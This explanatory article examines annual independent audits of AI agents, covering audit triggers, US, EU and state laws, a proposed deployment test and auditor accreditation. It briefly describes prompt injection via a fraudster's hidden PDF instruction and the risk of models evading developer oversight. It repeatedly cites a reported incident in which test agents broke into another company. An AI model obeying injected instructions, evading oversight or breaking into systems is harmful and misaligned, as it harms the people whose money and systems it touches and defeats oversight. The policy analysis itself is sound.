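# Annual independent audits of high-risk AI agents: who audits, what is tested and when results are due

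## What an annual independent audit of AI agents is

In an annual independent audit of an AI agent, an outsider with no stake in the result checks the agent and the organisation that runs it against written criteria, then signs a conclusion. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as browsers, code or payment systems, often with little human approval. The idea comes from financial auditing, where an outside firm checks a company's accounts each year so that investors don't have to rely on management's word. For agents, it is still mostly a proposal. Lawmakers have so far imposed audit duties mostly on developers of the largest AI models or on particular uses of AI.

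### How an agent differs from a chatbot

An AI agent receives a goal, works out the steps needed to reach it and carries them out itself, whereas a chatbot only replies to messages. To do this, an agent needs credentials, accounts, access to other systems and sometimes payment details, as the law firm Dickinson Wright points out in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties of an agent: it plans, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. The ability to change things outside itself matters most to an auditor, because a wrong payment takes effect immediately, while a wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it.

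The same model can be used in both a harmless agent and a dangerous one. Most agents share a similar design, as Nannini and colleagues observe, and their legal position depends on the field they work in, the actions they can take and the people whose rights those actions affect. The natural thing to audit is therefore a deployment, meaning an agent in use in a particular setting, with its model, tools, permissions, instructions and human supervisors.

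One of the agents in their taxonomy processes invoices. It extracts figures from PDF files, compares them with purchase orders, routes them for approval and triggers payment. Such a deployment can fail in at least five places:

- The model may misread an amount, or obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in the PDF (an attack known as prompt injection).
- A tool may misfire, for instance a banking interface that sends a payment twice after a time-out.
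- The permissions may be too wide, so that the agent can add new payees when its job is only to pay existing ones.
- The log may record the payment and omit the document that prompted it.
- The supervisor may approve two hundred invoices an hour without opening any of them.

Only the misread or manipulated invoice is a fault in the model, and a test of the model alone would miss the rest.

Responsibility for an agent is also divided. The developer, which trains the model, is often a different organisation from the deployer, which puts the agent into use, and under EU law a third company may be the provider of the agent itself. A deployer usually cannot see how the developer trained the model, and a developer may not know what permissions the deployer granted. This limits what any single audit can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent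 proposal for auditing developers, argues that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

### Audits and neighbouring kinds of check

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. They distinguish this from an evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation, and from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. People also use "audit" more loosely, for almost any outside look at an AI system.

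In a model evaluation of the invoice agent, testers run the underlying model on a thousand sample invoices and count the errors. In a red-team exercise, specialists act as attackers and try to make the agent pay a supplier that does not exist. They report the tricks that worked but can give little assurance about those nobody tried. In a certification, a body attests that a product or a management system meets a standard, usually for a fixed term and often after an audit. The certificate's value depends on that standard. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, told the US government that certifications generally test only whether a developer followed guidelines written by the company or its industry. In an inspection, a regulator acts under legal powers and can compel an answer. The European Union gained such powers over the most advanced models on 2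 August 2026, though the evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An auditor may use evaluations and red-team results as evidence, but the work is an audit because it ends in a signed conclusion, against stated criteria, about how the deployment performed over a stated period.

Checks also differ by who performs them. In a first-party check, the organisation examines itself, as when a bank's internal audit team reviews the bank's own invoice agent. In a second-party check, the examiner has a business relationship with the organisation, as when a customer reviews a supplier's agent under their contract. *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, recommends that companies write periodic reviews and audits of deployed agents into such contracts. In a third-party check, the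 only kind that is an independent audit, the examiner has no stake in the outcome, as when an unconnected audit firm examines the bank's agent and reports to a regulator.

Accountants also distinguish two levels of assurance, based on how sure the auditor claims to be. Limited assurance rests mainly on interviews and a review of documents, and the auditor words the conclusion negatively, such as "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the agent made payments without approval." Reasonable assurance requires much more testing and supports a positive statement, such as "in our opinion, the approval control worked throughout the year." Neither is a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate four-step scale for AI developers.

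### The parties and the yearly cycle

An audit involves three parties: the auditee, the auditor and a public authority. The auditee owes the auditor access, complete records and truthful answers. It also owes the authority a report on time and must fix the problems the auditor finds. The auditor owes the auditee confidentiality and a fair hearing. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the conclusion. The auditor also owes the authority and the public competence, independence and a report that shows its evidence. California's new auditor law, AB 1405, puts some of these duties into statute. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not hold interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and that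 their reports must set out scope, results and remedies. The authority owes the other two parties a clear rule about who must be audited, criteria that an auditor can apply, protection for trade secrets, and some action when it receives a bad report.

The law or a contract determines which deployments need an audit. The organisation being audited appoints an auditor recognised by the authority, and the auditor records the criteria and the period that the conclusion will cover. The organisation then gives the auditor access to its systems, records and staff. The auditor traces a sample of the agent's actions through the logs, tests the override and shutdown controls, and examines how the organisation noticed and reported incidents. The auditor's report gives most weight to material deviations, which are departures from the criteria serious enough to affect the conclusion. The organisation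 files the report with the authority and fixes the faults, and the next year's audit starts by checking those fixes.

### The case for outside audits

The main argument for independent audits is that outsiders cannot tell from published material alone whether a company's safety claims are true. Much of the evidence is not public, and some of it should not be, because a detailed account of a safeguard helps people who want to break it. An auditor bound by a non-disclosure agreement can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion about it, much as financial auditors do.

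Without an outside auditor, companies judge the safety of their own systems, which Brundage and colleagues describe as a conflict of interest. The company that decides whether a system is safe enough to release also loses money by waiting, and its safety staff may face pressure to narrow their tests or approve early. They add that close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts. As evidence that outsiders help, they cite tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. These tests are good evidence for outside scrutiny in general but weaker evidence for annual audits of AI agents, because the testers worked for governments and examined models before release, whereas a private auditor would examine a deployment already in use.

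Deployers have their own reasons to want an audit. In November 2026, four leading national regulators said that organisations remain responsible under existing rules for the agents they deploy (Poultney, 2026, *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*). One large provider's commercial terms also make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. An independent report can give a hospital or bank some proof, dated before anything went wrong, that it took reasonable care. Auditors who see many clients can also carry lessons from one to another, which no internal team can do.

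### The case against

Brundage and colleagues concede that automation will never entirely remove the cost of audits. An audit costs more when the auditor checks more things directly instead of taking them on trust. If audits are voluntary, only careful companies pay for them. The burden could be greater for deployers than for developers, because a company that runs thirty agents has thirty sets of tools and permissions to examine.

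A yearly audit may also be out of date soon after the auditor signs it. Developers update models, engineers change the surrounding software and users find new uses for it, so a conclusion that was correct at signing can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues make this point and propose adding reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring. These additions would address the problem but make audits more expensive, which strengthens the objection about cost.

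What auditors should test against is also unsettled. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on AI accountability, respondents disagreed on whether independent audits were possible before criteria had been agreed, according to NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Criteria for agents are even less developed. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents, and the draft European cybersecurity standard did not yet reflect the latest research on attacks against them. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently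 meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act.

The most serious objection is that a weak audit may be worse than none. Ellen P. Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent how an AI system performs or what risks it carries. A company chooses a lenient auditor, agrees on narrow criteria and advertises that it passed. Customers and regulators then look less closely than they would have without the audit. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a poor audit as "at best meaningless" and at worst an excuse for the harm it claims to reduce. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) call current approaches to AI auditing potentially harmful in themselves, although they prefer external audit to internal audit and want credible standards for it.

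Experience in other industries suggests that the worry is realistic. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on the auditing of companies' environmental and social claims, where companies chose and paid their own auditors, access was hard to obtain, standards were vague, and non-disclosure agreements let companies decide which findings became public. Supporters of AI audits often argue that the risk to an auditor's reputation keeps it honest, but that risk did not stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving the books of the energy company Enron. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Andersen's later collapse in support of the reputation argument.

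NTIA considered these complaints and still recommended mandatory audits for designated high-risk systems. It said an audit should at least be able to check a company's governance controls and its claims about performance and limitations. This minimum seems the best available reply to the objection about standards, because an auditor can check whether the invoice agent's log has gaps, or whether its stop button works, without a settled science of AI safety. Auditors cannot yet determine whether an agent is "safe" in general, and audit-washing is most likely to happen through reports that appear to do so.

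### What the law covers so far

Illinois has enacted the closest model, which requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The state's separate laws on AI auditors regulate who may audit but do not require anyone to commission an audit. The EU's AI Act has no legal category for agents. Its high-risk duties apply to listed uses and products, starting in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment and in August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These duties therefore cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not an ordinary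 invoice agent.

Governments have begun to write rules specifically for AI agents. In May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued guidelines on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as the first Chinese policy devoted to agents. Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026) summarises measures on technical infrastructure, standards and security.

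In the United States several bills followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. None of the federal proposals for mandatory audits had become law by November, by Tam's account, and the bills that deal with agents directly take other routes:

- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Murphy, would make operators and developers liable for hacking by their agents, as described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.
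- Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act concerns shopping agents and similar consumer tools. It would oblige platforms to admit authorised agents on the same terms as users, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding, identifying, monitoring and cutting off agents.

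The FRONTIER Act includes audits and would let the Commerce Department license the assessors, but it is aimed at developers (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Representative Trahan was reworking it in November to add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

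Of these bills, the Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to providing what an auditor of deployments would need. Its standards would cover a continuous inventory of agents and the power to revoke an agent's access at any time, according to the Office of Congressman Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into the agents they buy and deploy. The sponsors do not mention an independent audit in their announcement, so the bill would set criteria but not name anyone to check whether they are met.

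## Which deployments must be audited, and who must arrange it

Legislators have mostly used two triggers for audits and similar checks. In American laws and bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models), the trigger depends on how much money a developer earns or spends and how much computing power it used to train a model. In the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on hiring tools, it depends on what people use a system for. Neither trigger depends on what an agent can do inside a particular company, so a dangerous deployment may require no audit.

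| Measure | Status, early December 2026 | What brings a company or system in | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Nearly the same thresholds as Illinois | Published safety documents and incident reports, no mandatory audit |
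| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Same computing threshold, plus over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Annual independent audit |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal bill | Over $100 million in training compute, and at least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | Duty to keep a means of shutdown |
| EU AI Act | Enacted, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Listed uses and regulated products | Outside assessment for some, self-assessment for most listed uses |
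| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Automated tools that substantially assist or replace hiring and promotion decisions | Annual independent bias audit |

### Laws that start from the developer

Illinois, California and New York have frontier-AI laws built on the same template, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not require anyone to commission an audit.

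The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires a developer to hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later fine-tuning, and earned more than $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. If a developer's revenue first passes $500 million during 2028, it qualifies on 1 January 2029 and must start hiring auditors at the beginning of April.

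Under the Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to somebody else. This definition excludes most of those usually called deployers. A bank that connects an agent to its own accounts, for example, is not deploying it, however much money the agent can move. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, and has no duty to examine what the bank did with the model.

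The audit does cover agents that a large developer uses internally. The developer's safety framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if there is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model contributed materially. That exclusion could matter a good deal for agents, because many of their failures begin in a tool or a badly set permission.

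A few deployers might count as having trained a frontier model, because the Act adds the computing power of the original training run to that of any fine-tuning a developer later applies. A large bank that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it, for example, might qualify if a court read the definition broadly, though the text does not settle the point.

Other bills have used the Illinois act's thresholds or similar ones. Utah's HB 286 used the same computing and revenue figures but died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor plans to bring it back next session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). In Congress, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would have required audits by federally licensed bodies for frontier developers with revenue above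 $500 million (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Section-by-Section Summary*). McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) advised that the draft's requirements would not apply to most companies that merely use AI in their daily operations.

Obernolte and his co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, turned the draft's frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act in July. The thresholds changed partly because the June draft tested only revenue. As the online post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, a laboratory with rich investors and no sales could have trained frontier models under that draft without any duties under it. The July bill applies transparency and incident-reporting duties to every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. This only partly fixes the problem for audits, although the post treats it as fixed. The audit duty in the U.S. House of Representatives'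 *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still applies only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue over three years, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would be exempt.

The bill's thresholds could also become outdated. It lets a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, raise the computing, revenue and spending figures but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, some of those models will fall below the computing threshold, and the Under Secretary will be unable to lower it to cover them.

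Federal policy has become less settled since October. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may advance a revised bill without Obernolte. The July version would stop states from placing new audit duties on frontier developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois act among the bill's targets. Trahan's 19 November outline would instead preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but she had not published bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

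It may be hard to say which law is more protective. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the July bill. A developer with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would need one only under the July bill. To avoid double audits, Illinois lets developers comply through a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, provided that law requires independent audits that are at least as strict.

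Two other federal bills show how much a law's reach depends on the wording of its trigger. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The government would therefore review the model before any deployer had given an agent its permissions. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that an operator offers to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal OpenAI test on a model the company had not released. Broadband Breakfast therefore asks whether the bill, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, would cover a similar incident.

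### Laws that start from the use

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that existing product law already requires an outside body to assess, such as certain medical devices. The Act also treats a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, access to public benefits and some uses of biometrics.

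Only some of these systems need an outside assessor. For regulated products, the assessor is generally a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check conformity with EU rules. Biometric systems on the list also need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied recognised European standards. For all other systems on the list, including those used for recruitment and credit scoring, providers do the assessment themselves under Article 43 of the Act.

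Even where a notified body takes part, its work differs from an annual audit of a deployment. It assesses the provider's system and quality controls before the system goes on the market, and its certificate can last four or five years. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A deployer that gives an agent access to another database may never deal with the notified body.

A list of uses also suits narrow tools better than general agents. An agent that answers email, writes code and pays bills has no single purpose, and its provider can describe it as an office assistant. If a deployer then uses it to rank job applicants, the deployer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. But if the deployer only gives the agent administrator rights over every server the company owns, that may not involve any listed use, and the high-risk rules may never apply.

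Colorado's experience suggests broad use-based duties are also hard to keep in place. Its 2024 AI Act regulated both developers and deployers of systems that make important decisions about people. After lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department, the state replaced the act in May 2026 with a law based on notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

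### What happened when employers judged their own coverage

New York City has the longest experience with requiring organisations to have the AI tools they use audited every year. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

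The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision. The city's rules narrowed that phrase. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by a person. An employer that uses the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to disclose that decision or the reasons for it.

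In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites and job listings of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits, from fewer than one employer in twenty, and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have concluded that its tool fell outside the definition, or might have ignored the duty. They called this result "null compliance".

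The audits that did appear had suspiciously good results. Auditors under this law calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above that. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also decide that the law didn't cover its tool after all. Wright and colleagues suggest this discretion as a possible explanation for the good results.

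The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and staff misdirected three-quarters of them. Enforcement that relies on complaints will find few violations if complaints don't reach the right office, and few rejected applicants know that software ranked them.

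An audit rule for agents could avoid part of this problem by making companies declare whether the rule covers their agents. A company that believes its agent falls outside the rule would file a short statement saying so, with supporting facts, and a regulator could check a sample. Illinois has a similar requirement for large frontier developers, which must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier text of the law, requires the agency to publish a list of those that have filed. The developers' revenue and computing power are also easier to check than whether a score "substantially assists" a recruiter.

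### A proposed test for deployments

A test aimed at agents would start from what a deployment can do. Published schemes already cover most of what such a test would need. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels based on the user's role, from an operator who directs every step to an observer who can only watch and stop the agent. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the model's capability, a distinction that computing thresholds miss. Under Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), organisations should consider an agent's access to data and outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether its actions can be reversed. Neither determines who needs an annual audit.

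The following test is a proposal that combines these ideas, and no legislature has adopted it. Its numbers are illustrative. The deployer would answer four questions about each deployment:

1. Do the agent's credentials allow it to perform a serious act? The regulator would publish the list, which might include moving money, granting or refusing someone a job or benefit, deleting records, changing access rights and controlling machinery. Written instructions not to do these things would make no difference, because the agent may misread them or an attacker may override them.
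2. Can the deployer fully undo the act before anybody suffers a loss? Restoring a file from an untouched backup would count. Asking a stranger to return money would not.
3. How large is the exposure? A deployment would pass this threshold with 10,000 irreversible serious acts a year, or with the ability to cause more than $1 million in losses or a serious injury through one act.
4. Does a person approve each irreversible act before it happens, with enough time and information to refuse?

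A deployment would fall in the high tier and need an annual audit if the agent can perform serious acts that the deployer cannot undo, the exposure passes the threshold, and nobody properly approves each act.

The approval question is the easiest to abuse. The supervisor in the previous section who approves two hundred invoices an hour has eighteen seconds for each, and a company might hire more such supervisors just to avoid an audit. A regulator could require evidence that supervisors review cases before approving them, such as the time spent on each case and the number refused. A low refusal rate would prove little by itself, since supervisors of a good agent have few reasons to refuse.

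Deployers would also object that the thresholds of 10,000 acts and $1 million are arbitrary, and that nobody has the incident data to set better ones. Permissions also change more often than training runs do, so a deployment might enter and leave the tier several times a year. A sensible rule would count the widest permissions the agent held at any time during the year. The most serious objection is the number of audits. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the FRONTIER Act's highest tier contains roughly five companies, while a deployment test could bring in thousands. A regulator could begin with the $1 million threshold alone and add the 10,000-act threshold once there are enough auditors, but this would leave out high-volume agents whose individual mistakes are small.

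### Three deployments under the tests

A hypothetical payments firm uses 200 agents to issue one million refunds a year. The agents run on a model the firm rents from a large developer. They can pay refunds of up to $500 by themselves and must send larger ones, about 20,000 a year, to staff. The average refund is $40, so the agents handle about $40 million a year.

Illinois would require an audit of the developer that rents out the model, but not of the firm. Even if every refund in a year were wrong, the loss would be $40 million, against the $1 billion in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Paying refunds is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The proposed test would require the firm to have an audit because its agents have permission to move money, often cannot get it back, and make 980,000 payments a year that no person approves.

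This case also shows why a regulator should count agents together. If the firm treated each of its 200 agents as a separate deployment, each would make only 4,900 unapproved payments a year, which is less than 10,000. Agents that share a model, instructions and permissions are likely to share faults, so they should count as one deployment.

The firm could leave the tier by having people approve every refund. At one minute each, the 980,000 smaller refunds would take about 16,300 hours, or the work of nine full-time employees. That might cost more than the audit, and any gain in safety would depend on how carefully the employees checked each refund.

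The next case is a retailer that buys a hiring agent built on a modest model. It fills 40 vacancies a year, with 500 applicants for each, and its recruiters read only the top 20 applications the agent selects. Illinois's thresholds don't cover the agent if its developer is small. In the EU, recruitment is a high-risk use, but the provider can assess itself. In New York City, whether the retailer needs a bias audit depends on how much weight it says it gives the ranking. Under the proposed test, this deployment would need an audit too, because the recruiters never open 19,200 of the applications each year. They approve only the shortlist, and the retailer can't undo a rejection once it has filled the job.

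The last example is a twelve-person IT contractor with a single agent. The agent has administrator rights on the servers of forty accountancy firms and installs their updates overnight. It uses a freely available model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations and runs perhaps 3,000 commands a year. No developer threshold applies, and routine maintenance of an accountant's server is not a listed use in the EU. The proposed test still covers this agent, because a single mistaken command could delete a client's records along with the backups, and the loss could easily exceed $1 million.

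The strongest argument against applying the test to small companies is that an annual audit might be a heavy expense for a company of twelve. But the contractor has a cheaper option, which is to remove the agent's permission to delete backups or require a person to approve deletions. Either change could take the deployment out of the high tier, and would probably protect the accountants better than an audit.

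### Who must arrange the audit

Under the Illinois act, the developer hires the auditor, and under the EU's rules, the provider arranges any outside assessment. New York City makes the employer responsible for having an audit before it uses a hiring tool, although the vendor may commission one and share the result with its customers. However, an employer that has already used the tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' data only if it has also given the auditor its own data. Without that limit, a vendor could test its tool on one group of applicants and sell the result to an employer whose applicants are quite different.

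The organisation that can withdraw an agent's credentials should have to arrange its deployment audit. That organisation decides what the agent may do, keeps or can demand the logs, and can stop the agent if the auditor finds a fault. In the refund case, this is the payments firm, even though it did not train the model and cannot change it. When a developer runs agents on its own systems, the developer should arrange the audit. When an outsourcing company runs an agent for a client, both may be able to withdraw its credentials, so their contract should specify which of them commissions the audit. If it doesn't, the client is the better default because it chose to hand over the work.

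The payments firm's auditor will still need evidence that only the developer has, such as safety test results and the dates of model changes. Accountants face a similar problem when many companies use the same payroll processor. The processor commissions one report on its own controls, and each customer's auditor relies on that report for that part of the work. The report also lists the controls that customers must operate themselves. A company that sells the same refund agent to 300 shops could likewise commission one audit of the shared model and software. Each shop in the high tier would then need a smaller audit of its own permissions, supervisors and records.

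Such an arrangement works only if the developer cooperates, and a small deployer has little power to insist on that by contract. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate deployers and users, so a state could require the payments firm to have an audit. But the bill would also bar new state obligations on developers concerning third-party auditing of frontier models, and a court might read that to prevent the state from making the developer open its records to the firm's auditor. Broadband Breakfast also questions whether the bill's protections for state privacy and civil rights law would hold if courts read "developer" broadly. Under that reading, a bank that fine-tunes a model or a company that assembles agents from rented models could count as a developer and be exempt from a state's audit rule.

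## Who may audit: accreditation, registration and independence

A company can hire a licensed accounting firm to audit its accounts, but none of the laws described so far creates a licence for auditing AI agents. The company must therefore judge for itself whether an auditor is qualified, unless an outside body has already done so. That body might accredit the auditor, which means testing its competence and impartiality, or only register it, which means adding it to an official list.

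### Who checks the auditors

In many industries, an accreditation body assesses the auditors. For example, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service may examine a certification company that wants to audit banks. It reviews the company's procedures and staff qualifications and watches some of its audits. It then accredits the company for a stated kind of work, so accreditation in food safety does not qualify a company to certify AI. Accreditation bodies in different countries review one another, and no higher body reviews them.

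International standards govern each step:

- ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditation bodies. They must be impartial, must keep reassessing the organisations they accredit, and may not sell the services they accredit.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers companies that certify management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs part of its work. The people who carry out an audit may not also decide whether to grant the certificate. The certification company may not sell advice on building such systems. It visits the client at least once a year and repeats the full audit every three years.
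- ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for companies that certify AI management systems against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It covers what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take.

A management-system certificate does not show that an agent's controls work. Suppose the payments firm from the previous section holds one. The certification auditor may have seen a policy to test the refund agents' stop button every quarter, the name of the person responsible and a signed record of the last test. These could all be in order even if the button blocks new refunds but lets 300 queued ones go out. Somebody would have to press the button and watch the bank account to discover that. The certificate may also cover only one office or product line. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certificate holders to display the certification mark in a way that suggests a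 product has passed a test.

The breast implant scandal at the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse shows how large the gap can be. The company secretly filled implants with industrial silicone. The German company TÜV Rheinland assessed the manufacturer's quality system under EU law and made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. TÜV Rheinland never examined the implants or the manufacturer's business records, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice.

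ISO has separate standards for bodies that certify products and for testing laboratories. These are closer to what an agent audit needs, but they depend on agreed requirements and test methods, which hardly exist yet for agents. A management-system certificate still helps an agent auditor, who can use it to see who is responsible for each control and then spend more time on testing.

### How the EU designates notified bodies

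TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body, a kind of outside assessor that the EU's AI Act also uses for some high-risk systems. Under Articles 28 to 31 of the Act, each member state names a notifying authority, and companies that want to assess AI systems apply to the one in their own country. Most applicants would submit an accreditation certificate, but they can send other evidence of competence instead.

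The authority checks that the applicant has suitable staff and liability insurance. The applicant must also be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it is not. If nobody objects, the applicant can begin work on the types of AI system named in its designation. The authority can later suspend or withdraw the designation.

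This is stricter than anything American states have enacted, because an assessor must prove competence before its first assessment. However, it doesn't guarantee independence, since providers generally choose and pay their notified body.

### California's two auditor laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 creates a select group called independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements and designation criteria, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. The words "in operation" make the law more relevant to agents than most laws are, because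 much of an agent's risk comes from how a deployer sets it up. The law sets no date for the first designation.

Nobody in California has to hire one of these organisations. An early version of the bill would have given companies a strong reason to do so by making certification a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Legislators first weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and later removed it. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. Demand for these organisations will therefore depend on whether customers, insurers or later laws require a designated auditor.

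AB 1405 is broader and less selective. It requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses controls, processes or systems that an organisation has set up for its AI and needs in order to comply with state law. This definition can include audits of deployers as well as developers. But the auditor might not have to register if the payments firm commissions an audit only because a customer's contract requires it and state law doesn't require the controls being audited.

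To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, the California laws under which it works, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard procedure. It may remove trade secrets from the procedure. The law does not require the agency to test auditors' competence, and the registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement. A registered auditor must assign people who together have the necessary skills, and it may not audit a system or control that it helped to design or run. The agency can investigate a complaint and remove an auditor after giving it a chance to put things right, but it has no duty to inspect auditors that have drawn no complaints.

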